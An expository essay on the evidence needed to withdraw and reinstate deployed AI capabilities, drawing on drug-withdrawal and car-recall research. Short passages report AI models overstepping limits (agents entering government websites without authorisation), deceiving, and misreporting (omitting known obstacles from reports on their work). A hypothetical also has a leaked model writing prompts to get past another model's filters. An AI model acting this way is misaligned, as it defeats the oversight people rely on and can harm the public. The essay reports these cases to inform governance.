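# When to Withdraw a Deployed AI Capability, and What Should Justify Bringing It Back

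## What it means to withdraw a deployed AI capability

Withdrawing a deployed AI capability means ending or reducing users' access to something an AI product could already do. The capability may be a whole model, such as the one behind a chatbot, or a single function, such as editing photographs. Makers often decide to withdraw a capability themselves, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it replaced an overly flattering update of GPT-4o with an earlier version. Governments sometimes order a withdrawal, as with the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Many withdrawn products later return.

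In every such case, someone must decide how strong the evidence of harm should be before the product is switched off, and what the maker should show before switching it on again. Neither question has a settled answer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for AI companies that find a released model to be dangerous, borrowing heavily from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. It ends with a list of open questions, including when an automatic shut-off should trigger and what a company should have to do before it re-deploys a model or feature that it has pulled. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still counts such corrections among the field's unsolved problems. Drug regulators and carmakers have faced both questions for much longer, so their experience is worth studying alongside the short history of AI.

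### Models, features and uses

A model is a trained program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Customers seldom deal with the model alone. Reuel and colleagues treat an AI system as the model's data, code and weights together with the surrounding infrastructure and the design of the user interface. A feature is one function of the resulting product, such as voice conversation or web browsing. A use is what somebody does with the product, such as drafting a letter or screening job applicants. A capability at any of these levels is deployed once people outside the maker's own testing can use it.

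The distinction matters because a fault at one level may be best fixed at another. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives wrong drug doses. The maker could retrain the model, remove the health feature, or forbid only clinical use. One model commonly serves many products, so withdrawing it takes all of them down, including those that never caused trouble. If the maker removes only the feature, the fault may well remain in the model's API, the programming interface on which other companies build their own products.

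### From limits on users to shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five categories, which run roughly from mild to total.

| What the maker restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Users | Blocking accounts with a history of misuse |
| Frequency of use | Capping the number of prompts a customer can send in an hour |
| Capabilities or features | Filtering out answers that look like malware |
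| Uses | Barring the model from high-stakes work such as driving a car |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market for everyone |

The order is only rough. A maker can restrict users by blocking a few of them or by admitting only a short list of approved customers, which for most people amounts to a shutdown. Shutdown also has degrees. O'Brien and colleagues include a ban on re-deployment until independent reviewers approve, cutting power to the computers that run the model, and destroying the model, which is the only one of these that rules out a return.

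Makers can combine these measures. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, and customers discover that the higher cap makes autonomous agents practical. People then use some of these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and others to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the culprits and adding controls, and then lifts the cap. The company has withdrawn a capability and brought it back without cutting anyone off from the model entirely.

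### Suspension, rollback, recall and reinstatement

In the broad sense useful for comparing cases, withdrawal covers all five categories. A suspension is a withdrawal meant to be temporary, while a suspected fault is investigated or fixed. A rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one, so users keep a service but lose the newest version. Reinstatement restores users' access after a withdrawal, with or without new conditions. A restricted return is a reinstatement for fewer users or fewer uses than before, or under added monitoring.

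A withdrawal is compulsory when a public authority orders it and voluntary when the maker acts without an order, even if an order was about to be issued.

"Recall" usually means a formal action under product law to correct, replace or remove a product already in users' hands. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) draws on some 500 academic, industry and government documents and interviews with 25 practitioners, most of them at regulators, to establish what people mean by the word. Its definition covers "legally mandated or voluntary" actions that aim to keep unsafe or non-compliant consumer goods out of use. The paper also finds that the vocabulary differs between regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration alone has separate terms for a recall, a correction, a market withdrawal, routine servicing and a stock recovery.

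Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, a "withdrawal" is a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A "recall" is a measure to get a system back from the organisations that have it, take it out of service or disable its use. Switching off a chatbot that businesses already rely on would therefore be a recall under the Act, even though it would ordinarily be called a withdrawal. Anyone who counts AI withdrawals by searching official records for that word will miss cases.

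### What withdrawal is not

Withdrawing a deployed capability is different from holding back a model that was never released, though news coverage can make the two look alike. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

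The public never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so no customer lost a service and no other company's product broke. This makes a hold much easier to justify than a withdrawal. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), the complexity researcher Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone would debate the matter. Baronchelli also granted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. That uncertainty hardly matters for an unreleased model, but somebody has to estimate the likelihood of harm before withdrawing a model that many people rely on, because the withdrawal would disrupt their work.

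What happened after the hold is closer to reinstatement. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, and reported its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its makers and users intend, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like the older GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work. This is uncomfortably close to the deception that had stopped GPT-6.1. Because the findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, they do not by themselves show how far OpenAI had fixed the faults of the shelved GPT-6.1.

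Retirement for commercial reasons can look exactly like withdrawal to users, because the model disappears either way. Makers retire old models because newer ones are cheaper to run or sell better. They need no evidence of harm to do so, and nobody expects them to set conditions for bringing the model back. The distinction is harder to draw when a model due for retirement has also drawn safety complaints. Whether its removal counts as retirement or withdrawal then depends on the maker's reason, and outsiders may have only the maker's word for what that was.

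A recalled product often stays with its owner. Astvansh and colleagues describe how Tesla corrected a defect in Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature, with a software update over the internet while US safety officials were investigating 12 crashes. Tesla had told neither the officials nor the owners about the update. The officials replied that the law requires a carmaker to start a recall by notifying them. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such fixes. Both positions make sense. The legal duty is to report a defect and remedy it, and an update can satisfy that duty while every car stays on the road. But the word "recall" can mislead drivers into thinking that the cars are going back to the dealer, and the number of recalls is a poor measure of how often owners lose the use of a product.

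### Hosted models and published weights

Most of the best-known AI models run on computers that the maker controls, or that a cloud company runs on its behalf, and users reach them over the internet. The maker of such a model can cut off all users within minutes, whereas a drug company has to trace packets through pharmacies and homes, and a carmaker traditionally has to write to owners and rely on them to visit a dealer. The maker can also restore access just as quickly, which ought to make a precautionary suspension less daunting than it is for a physical product.

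A deployed capability can also cause serious harm before people have time to meet and decide how to respond. O'Brien and colleagues point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. They therefore suggest that some restrictions should trigger automatically, as circuit breakers halt trading on a stock exchange, while people keep the power to step in when the automatic limits miss something.

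Shutting down a model may be technically easy but still do harm. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that other businesses had not yet had time to build much on either. They expect companies to hesitate more as other firms build a model into their products, because a sudden shutdown then breaks applications, sends customers to competitors and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. They recommend that customers whose work is critical have a fallback ready, such as an older model or a human operator, and that contracts reserve the maker's right to restrict access.

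None of this works once a maker has published a model's weights. Anyone can then download the file, copy it and run it on their own machines. The maker can stop offering the download, but it can't control the existing copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their plan because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Theft has the same result as publication. If a partner company holds the weights under licence, the maker has more control, because a contract can require the partner to follow its decision to withdraw.

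Published weights can also weaken control over hosted models. In another hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters on a competitor's stronger, hosted model. The competitor eventually removes access even for trusted customers, because attackers could break into their accounts. If freely available models soon catch up with the one a company has withdrawn, the withdrawal achieves little beyond a delay. For a company that intends to publish weights, the important decision therefore comes before release. Afterwards it can warn people or issue a better version, but users who prefer the old one will keep it.

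### Missed faults and false alarms

People have to decide whether to withdraw a feature before the facts are certain. They can mistakenly leave a harmful feature in service (a missed fault) or withdraw one that was acceptably safe (a false alarm).

Avoiding one tends to produce more of the other, because sound and faulty features give off overlapping signals. A perfectly good feature attracts some complaints, and a dangerous one may run quietly for weeks. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a service that suspends itself for most users once customers mark more than 3 per cent of its answers as unsatisfactory. Suppose a company applies a limit of this kind to 100 features, of which 10 have a real fault. With invented but plausible figures, the results might look like this:

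| Limit on unsatisfactory answers | Missed faults (of 10 faulty features) | False alarms (of 90 sound features) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0 | 30 |
| 3 per cent | 2 | 9 |
| 5 per cent | 5 | 1 |

Changing the limit never lowers the numbers in both columns at once. The 3 per cent limit in the middle row leaves nine in ten sound features running, yet 9 of the 17 features it switches off are sound. Because sound features far outnumber faulty ones, most suspensions can be unnecessary even when the limit wrongly suspends only a small share of sound features.

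In principle, a test that better separates faulty features from sound ones would make the maker less likely either to withdraw a sound feature or to keep a faulty one. But gathering evidence takes time, and a faulty feature goes on doing harm in the meantime unless the maker suspends it. Suspending a feature while still gathering evidence means accepting the risk of a false alarm.

False alarms can also cause missed faults. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff who have seen too many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too. They add that setting the threshold for a response too high could be catastrophic if it leads a company to ignore a real danger. They suggest requiring stronger evidence for more severe responses, so that weak evidence would be enough to start filtering answers but only strong evidence would justify a shutdown. This eases the dilemma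 but doesn't remove it, because some faults have no gentle remedy and a filter that blocks too much is itself a small false alarm.

A missed fault also tends to come to light eventually, through injuries or lawsuits, while a false alarm may never be discovered, because a feature that is switched off produces no further record of how safe it was. Companies and regulators that learn only from the mistakes they can see will therefore learn mostly from missed faults. The threshold for withdrawing a feature should depend on how much worse one error is than the other, which has to be calculated from the harms of both.

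The maker can make both errors again when deciding whether to reinstate a feature. Bringing it back with its fault intact is another missed fault, and keeping it off long after a successful repair is a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for re-deploying a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, with outside auditors involved in the testing. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said in the Science Media Centre round-up that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave its cause in place, so the maker needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

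## Why drugs are withdrawn, on what evidence and how late

When doctors report that an approved medicine may be injuring patients, drug regulators must risk either leaving a harmful drug on sale or acting on a false alarm. They have made that choice hundreds of times since the 1950s, which gives researchers enough cases to study what evidence regulators had and how long they took to act on it.

### The legal grounds

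A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, so compulsory withdrawal means suspending or revoking that approval. eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the American grounds. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act if tests or experience with patients show that a drug is unsafe in its approved use. It can also act on the weaker finding that the drug is "not shown to be safe" when new evidence is considered together with the old. The agency then has to show only that the original case for the drug's safety is no longer adequate, not that the drug is dangerous. Other grounds include a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and untrue statements in the company's application.

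The FDA normally has to offer the company a hearing before it withdraws approval, but in an emergency the hearing comes afterwards. The statute allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to suspend an approval "immediately" on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health" (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938).

Article 116 of the EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires authorities to suspend, revoke or vary a drug's authorisation on four main grounds: if they consider that the drug is harmful, that it doesn't work, that its balance of risk and benefit is unfavourable, or that its composition is not what the company declared. In Case C-120/97 (reproduced by the legal database Lexploria), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may withdraw a drug that "may prove to be harmful" before the EU's medicines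 committee has given its opinion.

A new EU pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines. The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026 keeps all four grounds and adds another for serious risks to the environment or public health that the company has not addressed. It also requires a company that voluntarily withdraws a drug to declare whether it did so on any of the legal grounds.

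None of these texts specifies how much evidence of harm is enough to withdraw a drug. The American rule requires proof that a drug works to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but it accepts "clinical or other experience" as evidence that a drug is dangerous. A regulator can therefore lawfully withdraw a drug on a kind of evidence that would not be enough to approve it.

Regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. A reaction that would justify withdrawing a mild painkiller may be tolerable in a drug for an otherwise fatal disease. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, adds that the decision depends on how many conditions the drug treats and whether patients have alternatives. A drug can also be withdrawn without evidence of new harm. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, lists two that left the Canadian market because studies had failed to show a benefit.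 By the same logic, the case for suspending an AI feature is weaker when its users have no alternative.

### Companies usually act before an order

Drug withdrawals recorded as voluntary are often made under pressure from the regulator. Under the FDA's rule, the agency can tell a company that a problem is serious enough to justify removing a drug from the market, and ask the company to give up its right to a hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, note that companies may also withdraw a drug once it is clear the regulator will act.

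*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), the most recent count, lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers stopped selling 88 of them, and the FDA withdrew the other 78. The FDA made most of the removals from 1961 to 1978, and manufacturers made most of them from 1994 to 2021.

These totals are a rough guide at best. The 88 include drugs withdrawn because they had stopped making money, as well as the anaesthetic thiopental, whose maker objected to its use in executions. On the other hand, Bindel and Seifert describe the painkiller rofecoxib as banned by the FDA, whereas Charles and colleagues record that its manufacturer withdrew it voluntarily. The shift towards removal by the manufacturer still fits the usual account, in which a company facing a safety problem withdraws its drug before a regulator forces it to.

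### The evidence behind 462 withdrawals

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the broadest study of what regulators knew when they withdrew drugs. The researchers searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals, and found 644 withdrawn products. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter preparations, drugs withdrawn for purely commercial reasons and a few others, which left 462, nearly all first withdrawn between 1953 and 2013.

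For each product, they looked for the best evidence available before the year any country first withdrew it. They graded that evidence on the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's five-level scale, which ranks types of study by how well they guard against error.

| Level | Best evidence before the first withdrawal | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review, which pools earlier studies | 6 | 1.3% |
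| 2 | Randomised trial | 27 | 5.8% |
| 3 | Non-randomised study following groups of patients | 43 | 9.3% |
| 4 | Case reports and similar | 330 | 71.4% |
| 5 | Reasoning from how the drug acts, including animal studies | 56 | 12.1% |

A case report is a doctor's account of a patient who fell ill after taking a drug. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Level 4 also includes case-control studies, which compare sick people with healthy ones, so the 71 per cent may slightly overstate the reliance on case reports alone. Still, more than four in five products had no evidence better than Level 4.

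Withdrawals have come to depend less on case reports. Among drugs launched in the 1950s and later withdrawn, case reports were the best evidence for 58 of 68, or 85 per cent. The share was about two-thirds for those launched in the 1980s and 35 per cent, or 9 of 26, for those launched between 2000 and 2008. The last group is small and, because the data stop in 2013, includes only drugs withdrawn within a few years of launch, which may not be typical of their generation. But the share also fell in every decade before that, so the trend doesn't depend on the last group alone.

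The grading is also limited because it reflects only the evidence available to the first country to withdraw a drug. Regulators who acted later may have had much more. A companion study by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined 25 slimming drugs and found that 80 per cent of the withdrawals rested on case reports. It grades sibutramine, one of the 25, at Level 4 because Italy temporarily withdrew it on that level of evidence in 2002, although the EU and the United States didn't withdraw it until 2010.

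### How long withdrawals take

In the main study, Onakpoya and colleagues found that the median time from a drug's launch to the first published report of the harmful reaction was 8 years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere was 6 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years. A quarter of all the products were not withdrawn anywhere until at least 15 years after the first report.

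Reports of adverse reactions have come sooner for newer drugs, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. But they found no consistent decrease in the time from report to withdrawal, at least for drugs launched since 1960. Regulators also acted no faster on drugs whose reactions came to light early. On this account, harmful drugs now leave the market sooner mainly because people notice the harm sooner.

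Rawson disputed this within days. Over 40 per cent of the products went on sale before 1961, when most countries had no agency monitoring drug safety, and 23 of them dated from before 1900. Rawson regrouped the same data by launch date and got a very different picture:

| Launched | Products | Median years, launch to first report | Median years, first report to first withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
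| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 |

Rawson also saw no reason why early reports should lead to quick withdrawals. A serious reaction may take years to recognise but only days to act on, and one found soon after launch may not need urgent action.

Rawson is right that grouping Victorian remedies with modern drugs hides a great deal, but the table doesn't show that the improvement is as large as it looks. A drug launched in 2005 appears in it only if some country had withdrawn it by 2013, which rules out a long delay, whereas a drug from the 1950s could be withdrawn half a century later and still be counted. A better clue comes from Onakpoya and colleagues themselves, who found that over 80 per cent of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, against just over half for the whole set.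 If they counted by date of withdrawal, as their wording suggests, the cut-off doesn't distort this comparison and regulators have become quicker.

A gap of three or six years is also not necessarily all culpable delay. Researchers picked out the "first report" already knowing which drug turned out to be dangerous. At the time, it was one report among thousands, most of them about drugs that are still on sale. Culpable delay starts when a careful regulator should have been convinced, and nobody has measured the delay from that point for all 462 products.

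Some delays are hard to excuse. Benfluorex, a French drug for overweight patients with diabetes, went on sale in 1976. Cases of damaged heart valves began to appear in 2003, but the drug stayed on the market until 2009. In their study of slimming drugs, Onakpoya and colleagues cite an estimate that the drug caused at least 1,300 deaths in France alone. Regulators seem to move faster when they know people are dying. For the slimming drugs linked to deaths, the median time from first report to withdrawal was one year.

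Lexchin examined every new drug that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Of the 528 drugs, 22 (4.2 per cent) had been withdrawn by October 2013, 19 of them clearly for safety reasons. The share withdrawn changed little between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. It falls between the figures for the United States (2.9 per cent) and the EU (5.5 per cent), though those cover other periods. Half the withdrawals came within 1,271 days of approval, or about three and a half years. One antipsychotic was withdrawn after 231 days and a hormone treatment after more than 21 years.

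Eleven of the 22 drugs had carried no serious safety warning before they were withdrawn. For the other eleven, the gap between warning and withdrawal ran from 23 days to more than eight years. Lexchin could find no public explanation of what had changed in the few weeks between warning and withdrawal for the fastest of them. Health Canada's draft guidance on when to warn the public referred only to "sound scientific judgement". Regulators evidently have some kind of threshold, but outsiders have to infer it from their decisions.

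### Disagreement between countries

Regulators often reach different decisions about the same drug, which suggests that the evidence doesn't usually settle the matter. According to Onakpoya and colleagues, only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were rarer in Africa than on any other continent, which Onakpoya and colleagues link to weak regulators. The World Health Organization judged that only 4 per cent of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety.

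The figure of 179 exaggerates the disagreement to an unknown extent. As Rawson objects, nobody recorded where each drug had been on sale, and a drug sold only in France can only be withdrawn there. But some disagreements are clear, even among experienced regulators in wealthy countries. European regulators and New Zealand withdrew the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, while the United States, Canada and Australia kept it under restrictions so tight that few patients could get it. These decisions differed less than they appear to, since both groups thought most patients should stop taking the drug.

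Charles and colleagues looked for withdrawn drugs on national lists of essential medicines, which governments use to decide what to pay for. Of 137 lists, 136 contained at least one medicine that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve. The antipsychotic thioridazine appeared on 39, though it had been withdrawn worldwide in 2005 because it disturbs the heart's rhythm. That looks like neglect, or lists that nobody had updated. The antibiotic neomycin is a less clear case. Bangladesh banned it in 1982, but 105 countries still listed it, and Charles and colleagues think it may be reasonable to keep. If so, the ban may have been unnecessary, or it may have suited Bangladesh's own needs and alternatives.

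### Sensible caution or false alarms

Regulators' heavy reliance on case reports could mean that they sensibly refuse to wait for better proof while patients are being harmed, or that they withdraw good drugs because of coincidences.

Charles and colleagues argue that weak evidence can justify withdrawing a drug when the suspected harm is serious, and that it would be unethical to go on exposing patients just to obtain stronger evidence. Trials may not provide that evidence anyway. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 per cent chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will produce no cases. Once a million people take the drug, there will be about 100 cases, and doctors will start to write them up.

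How much a case report proves also depends on how rare the illness is. If 100,000 people take a drug for a year, and the illness normally strikes one person in a million each year, the expected number of cases is 0.1 and the chance of three or more by coincidence is below one in 5,000. Regulators watch many combinations of drug and illness, however, so a few such coincidences will still occur. The slimming drug aminorex was linked by doctors to one such rare illness, an often fatal disease of the lung arteries, and the first country to withdraw it did so in the year of the first report.

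Heart attacks are different because they are common. If 500 of those 100,000 people would have had one anyway and the drug causes 100 more, a doctor looking at a single patient can't tell whether the drug was responsible. The increase can be detected only by comparing people who take the drug with people who don't. Rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, and it stayed on sale in Canada for nearly five years, the last two and a half of them under a serious warning. Charles and colleagues cite an estimate that it and related painkillers caused some 30,000 excess deaths in the United States.

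So the Oxford levels are a poor measure of how convincing the evidence was in a given case. Similarly, a saved conversation in which a chatbot recommends a lethal dose is enough to show that this can happen, but no number of individual stories could show that the chatbot makes its users lonelier on average.

Strong evidence can also be available quickly. European regulators approved the slimming drug rimonabant in 2006 and moved to suspend it in October 2008 over psychiatric harm. By then, systematic reviews had already given them Level 1 evidence. Speed and proof conflict partly because so little testing is done once a drug is on sale. Onakpoya and colleagues complain that case reports often don't lead to formal studies, and suggest temporary suspensions or restrictions while such studies are under way.

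False alarms are harder to test for, especially when studies exclude drugs that returned to the market, which are the most likely examples. Lexchin left out a group of amphetamine salts because they had returned to the Canadian market after six months, and Charles and colleagues excluded every drug that had returned to the country that withdrew it. These exclusions were reasonable because both studies were about drugs that were too dangerous to sell, but excluding reinstated drugs makes regulators look more accurate than they are.

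The more serious gap is that a study of withdrawals leaves out the suspected drugs that regulators rightly kept. The 71 per cent figure describes the evidence behind withdrawals, not how often case reports lead to one. A regulator that withdrew every drug after its first bad report and one that withdrew only one in twenty could both produce the same 71 per cent, though the first would cause far more false alarms.

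The limited evidence suggests that regulators are closer to the second. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the drugs under an alert were withdrawn. About a third of the alerts in Spain led to restrictions on a drug's use, and changes to the official product information were even more common. Lexchin reports that in Canada just under a quarter of new drugs eventually receive a serious warning or leave the market, while only about 4 per cent leave the market. Regulators apparently issue warnings or restrictions quite readily on the basis of case reports, but fully withdraw only a small minority of the drugs they worry about.

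## What triggers a vehicle recall and why recalls come late

Carmakers in the United States can sell a new model without a regulator's approval, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for dangerous faults once the cars are on the road. In this respect cars resemble AI products more than drugs do. A recall is also less drastic than withdrawing a drug, because it usually means a free repair.

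### The legal test

A manufacturer must recall a vehicle that does not meet a federal safety standard, such as those for brakes and lighting, or that has a safety-related defect. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* quotes the statute, which defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident.

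The law sets no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk. NHTSA explains the idea with examples instead. Steering parts that suddenly break, accelerators that stick and windscreen wipers that fail count as safety defects. Broken air conditioning, poor paint and heavy oil consumption don't, and neither does ordinary wear on parts that owners expect to replace, such as brake pads. The defect must also potentially exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture.

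The balance of benefit and risk decides whether a drug stays on the market, but it matters less for a car that a dealer can repair. An AI company is like a carmaker if it can fix a feature while people keep using it, and more like a drug company if it can only switch the feature off.

A maker must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known that the defect existed, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). It then has 60 days to notify owners. The five-day limit dates back to at least 1971, when the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead. In NHTSA's letter of reply, *FMVSR INTERPRETATION*, Carter (1971) described the limit as running from when a defect "has been determined to be safety related".

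A maker that spends two years deciding whether it has a safety defect can still meet the five-day deadline for reporting it. The words "should have known" give some protection against makers that put off the decision. But applying them requires establishing when a careful maker would have reached a conclusion, and the maker holds most of the evidence.

### From complaint to order

NHTSA received 75,267 complaints from the public in 2019, and 32,482 of them needed a closer look. Manufacturers also send it quarterly "early warning" reports, covering deaths and injuries blamed on possible defects, warranty claims, customer complaints and property damage. When deciding whether to investigate, staff consider how often a fault occurs, relative to the number of vehicles and their time on the road, and how bad the result could be. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation.

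They score severity from 1 to 5. The score combines the likely injury with the chance that an ordinary driver would notice the fault, for example through a warning light or a strange noise. They then cross it with a frequency level, also from 1 to 5, to get a green, yellow or red rating. NHTSA's general-purpose version, which it published in 2020, works like this:

| Severity score | Would a driver notice? | Likely injury | Frequency at which the rating turns yellow | Frequency at which it turns red |
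|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Poor chance or none | Severe or fatal | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Poor chance or none | Moderate | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Reasonable chance | Severe or fatal | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Reasonable chance | Moderate | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | Not considered | Minor | 5 | Never |

A hidden fault that causes moderate injuries scores higher than an obvious fault that can kill. This makes sense if drivers who notice a problem usually stop or get it repaired. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot, whose users can dismiss an absurd answer but may act on a wrong dose that sounds plausible.

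The table is also more explicit than anything in the drug regulators' laws, since it sets out how much rarer a more serious fault can be and still get the same rating. But it isn't a complete threshold, because NHTSA defines the rates behind the frequency levels separately for each type of hazard, and a red rating doesn't oblige the agency to act.

If the director of NHTSA's defects office decides to investigate, the case normally starts as a preliminary evaluation. Investigators ask the maker for technical documents and its records of complaints, crashes and claims. If they need more, they move to an engineering analysis, in which they can test vehicles, survey owners and question rival makers about similar models. When the evidence points to a safety defect and the maker still hasn't acted, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the case before the agency formally requests a recall.

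As a last resort, NHTSA can order a recall. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency must prove that the defect exists and affects safety, with evidence that outweighs the maker's. The agency therefore needs stronger evidence as the case proceeds, from a suspicious pattern of complaints at the start to enough to persuade a judge.

Few recalls reach court. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, counted 28,231 recalls in NHTSA's files and found that makers began 83 per cent of them without an NHTSA investigation. In most of the other 17 per cent, which NHTSA calls "influenced" recalls, the maker agreed to the recall before the agency reached a formal finding.

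### What investigators find, and who already knew

Damavandi and Astvansh collected the documents that NHTSA published when it opened and closed investigations from January 2009 to May 2021. The agency opened 628 investigations in that period and closed 577. Of the closed investigations, 309 led to at least one recall and 268 led to none. Earlier research had mostly looked only at investigations that ended in a recall, and the studies of withdrawn drugs have the same limitation.

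The near-even split suggests that NHTSA opens investigations before it is sure, but the 46 per cent should not be read as a false-alarm rate. Some of the 268 cases may have continued, because NHTSA closes a preliminary evaluation when it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. The 309 need similar care, because they include inquiries into whether a maker had properly carried out a recall it had already announced. An investigation that finds nothing also does far less harm than an unnecessary withdrawal, since opening one takes no car off the road.

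The documents also show that when NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received 44 complaints on average, while the maker had received 222. The maker had more in every year except 2016. Damavandi and Astvansh suggest an innocent reason: drivers complain to their dealer and may not know that NHTSA exists.

The five-to-one ratio is approximate. The combined count, which removes duplicates, averages 306, but the two separate averages add up to only 266, so the averages must cover somewhat different sets of investigations. Even allowing for a good deal of error, the gap is wide enough that the maker is usually in a position to spot a pattern first. The gap is likely to be even wider for a hosted AI model, because the company can keep records of conversations that no regulator or customer sees as a whole.

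### How long each stage takes

Any estimate of delay depends on when the clock starts. Damavandi and Astvansh report several intervals, which overlap and so can't be added together:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Mean days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA receives the first complaint that it later links to the case | NHTSA opens an investigation | 937 | 567 |
| NHTSA opens the investigation | NHTSA closes it | 320 | 212 |
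| The maker becomes aware of the defect | NHTSA receives the recall notice | 579 | – |
| NHTSA receives the recall notice | The maker notifies owners | 26 | 34 |

The paper's text gives the first mean as 937 days, but a table in the same paper gives 1,735. The table also lists an average of 471 complaints per investigation, although 16,985 complaints across 628 investigations is only 27 each. It therefore probably averages over complaints rather than investigations, so that a case with 500 complaints counts 500 times. If so, 937 days is the correct mean for investigations, and the median of 567 days is a better guide to a typical one. The longest gap was nearly 16 years.

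The first complaint, like the "first report" of a drug's side effect, was identified in hindsight, so for much of the 937 days NHTSA may not yet have had a good reason to act.

The 579-day average comes from joining the investigations to the data set in *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022). Its authors read the accounts that makers filed with 2,120 recalls between 2009 and 2018, and noted when each maker said it had learned of the defect and when it decided on a recall. Only about 140 of the recalls that NHTSA had influenced appear in both sets, so the average describes contested cases rather than recalls in general. It also shows how little the five-day rule restrains makers, because the five days start only when a company concludes that a defect affects safety, which can be a year and a half after it learns of the defect.

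Recalls usually begin before NHTSA's investigation ends. On average, the manufacturer's notice arrived three to six months before the agency closed the investigation, partly because NHTSA often closes a preliminary evaluation once it learns that a recall is under way. The length of an investigation is therefore a poor measure of how long drivers waited for a remedy, which matters when judging the most critical official review of NHTSA's work.

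### The 2023 audit and NHTSA's reply

*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an outside audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, examined a random sample of 27 of the 69 investigations NHTSA opened in 2018 and 2019. All but one had missed NHTSA's own targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of one year.

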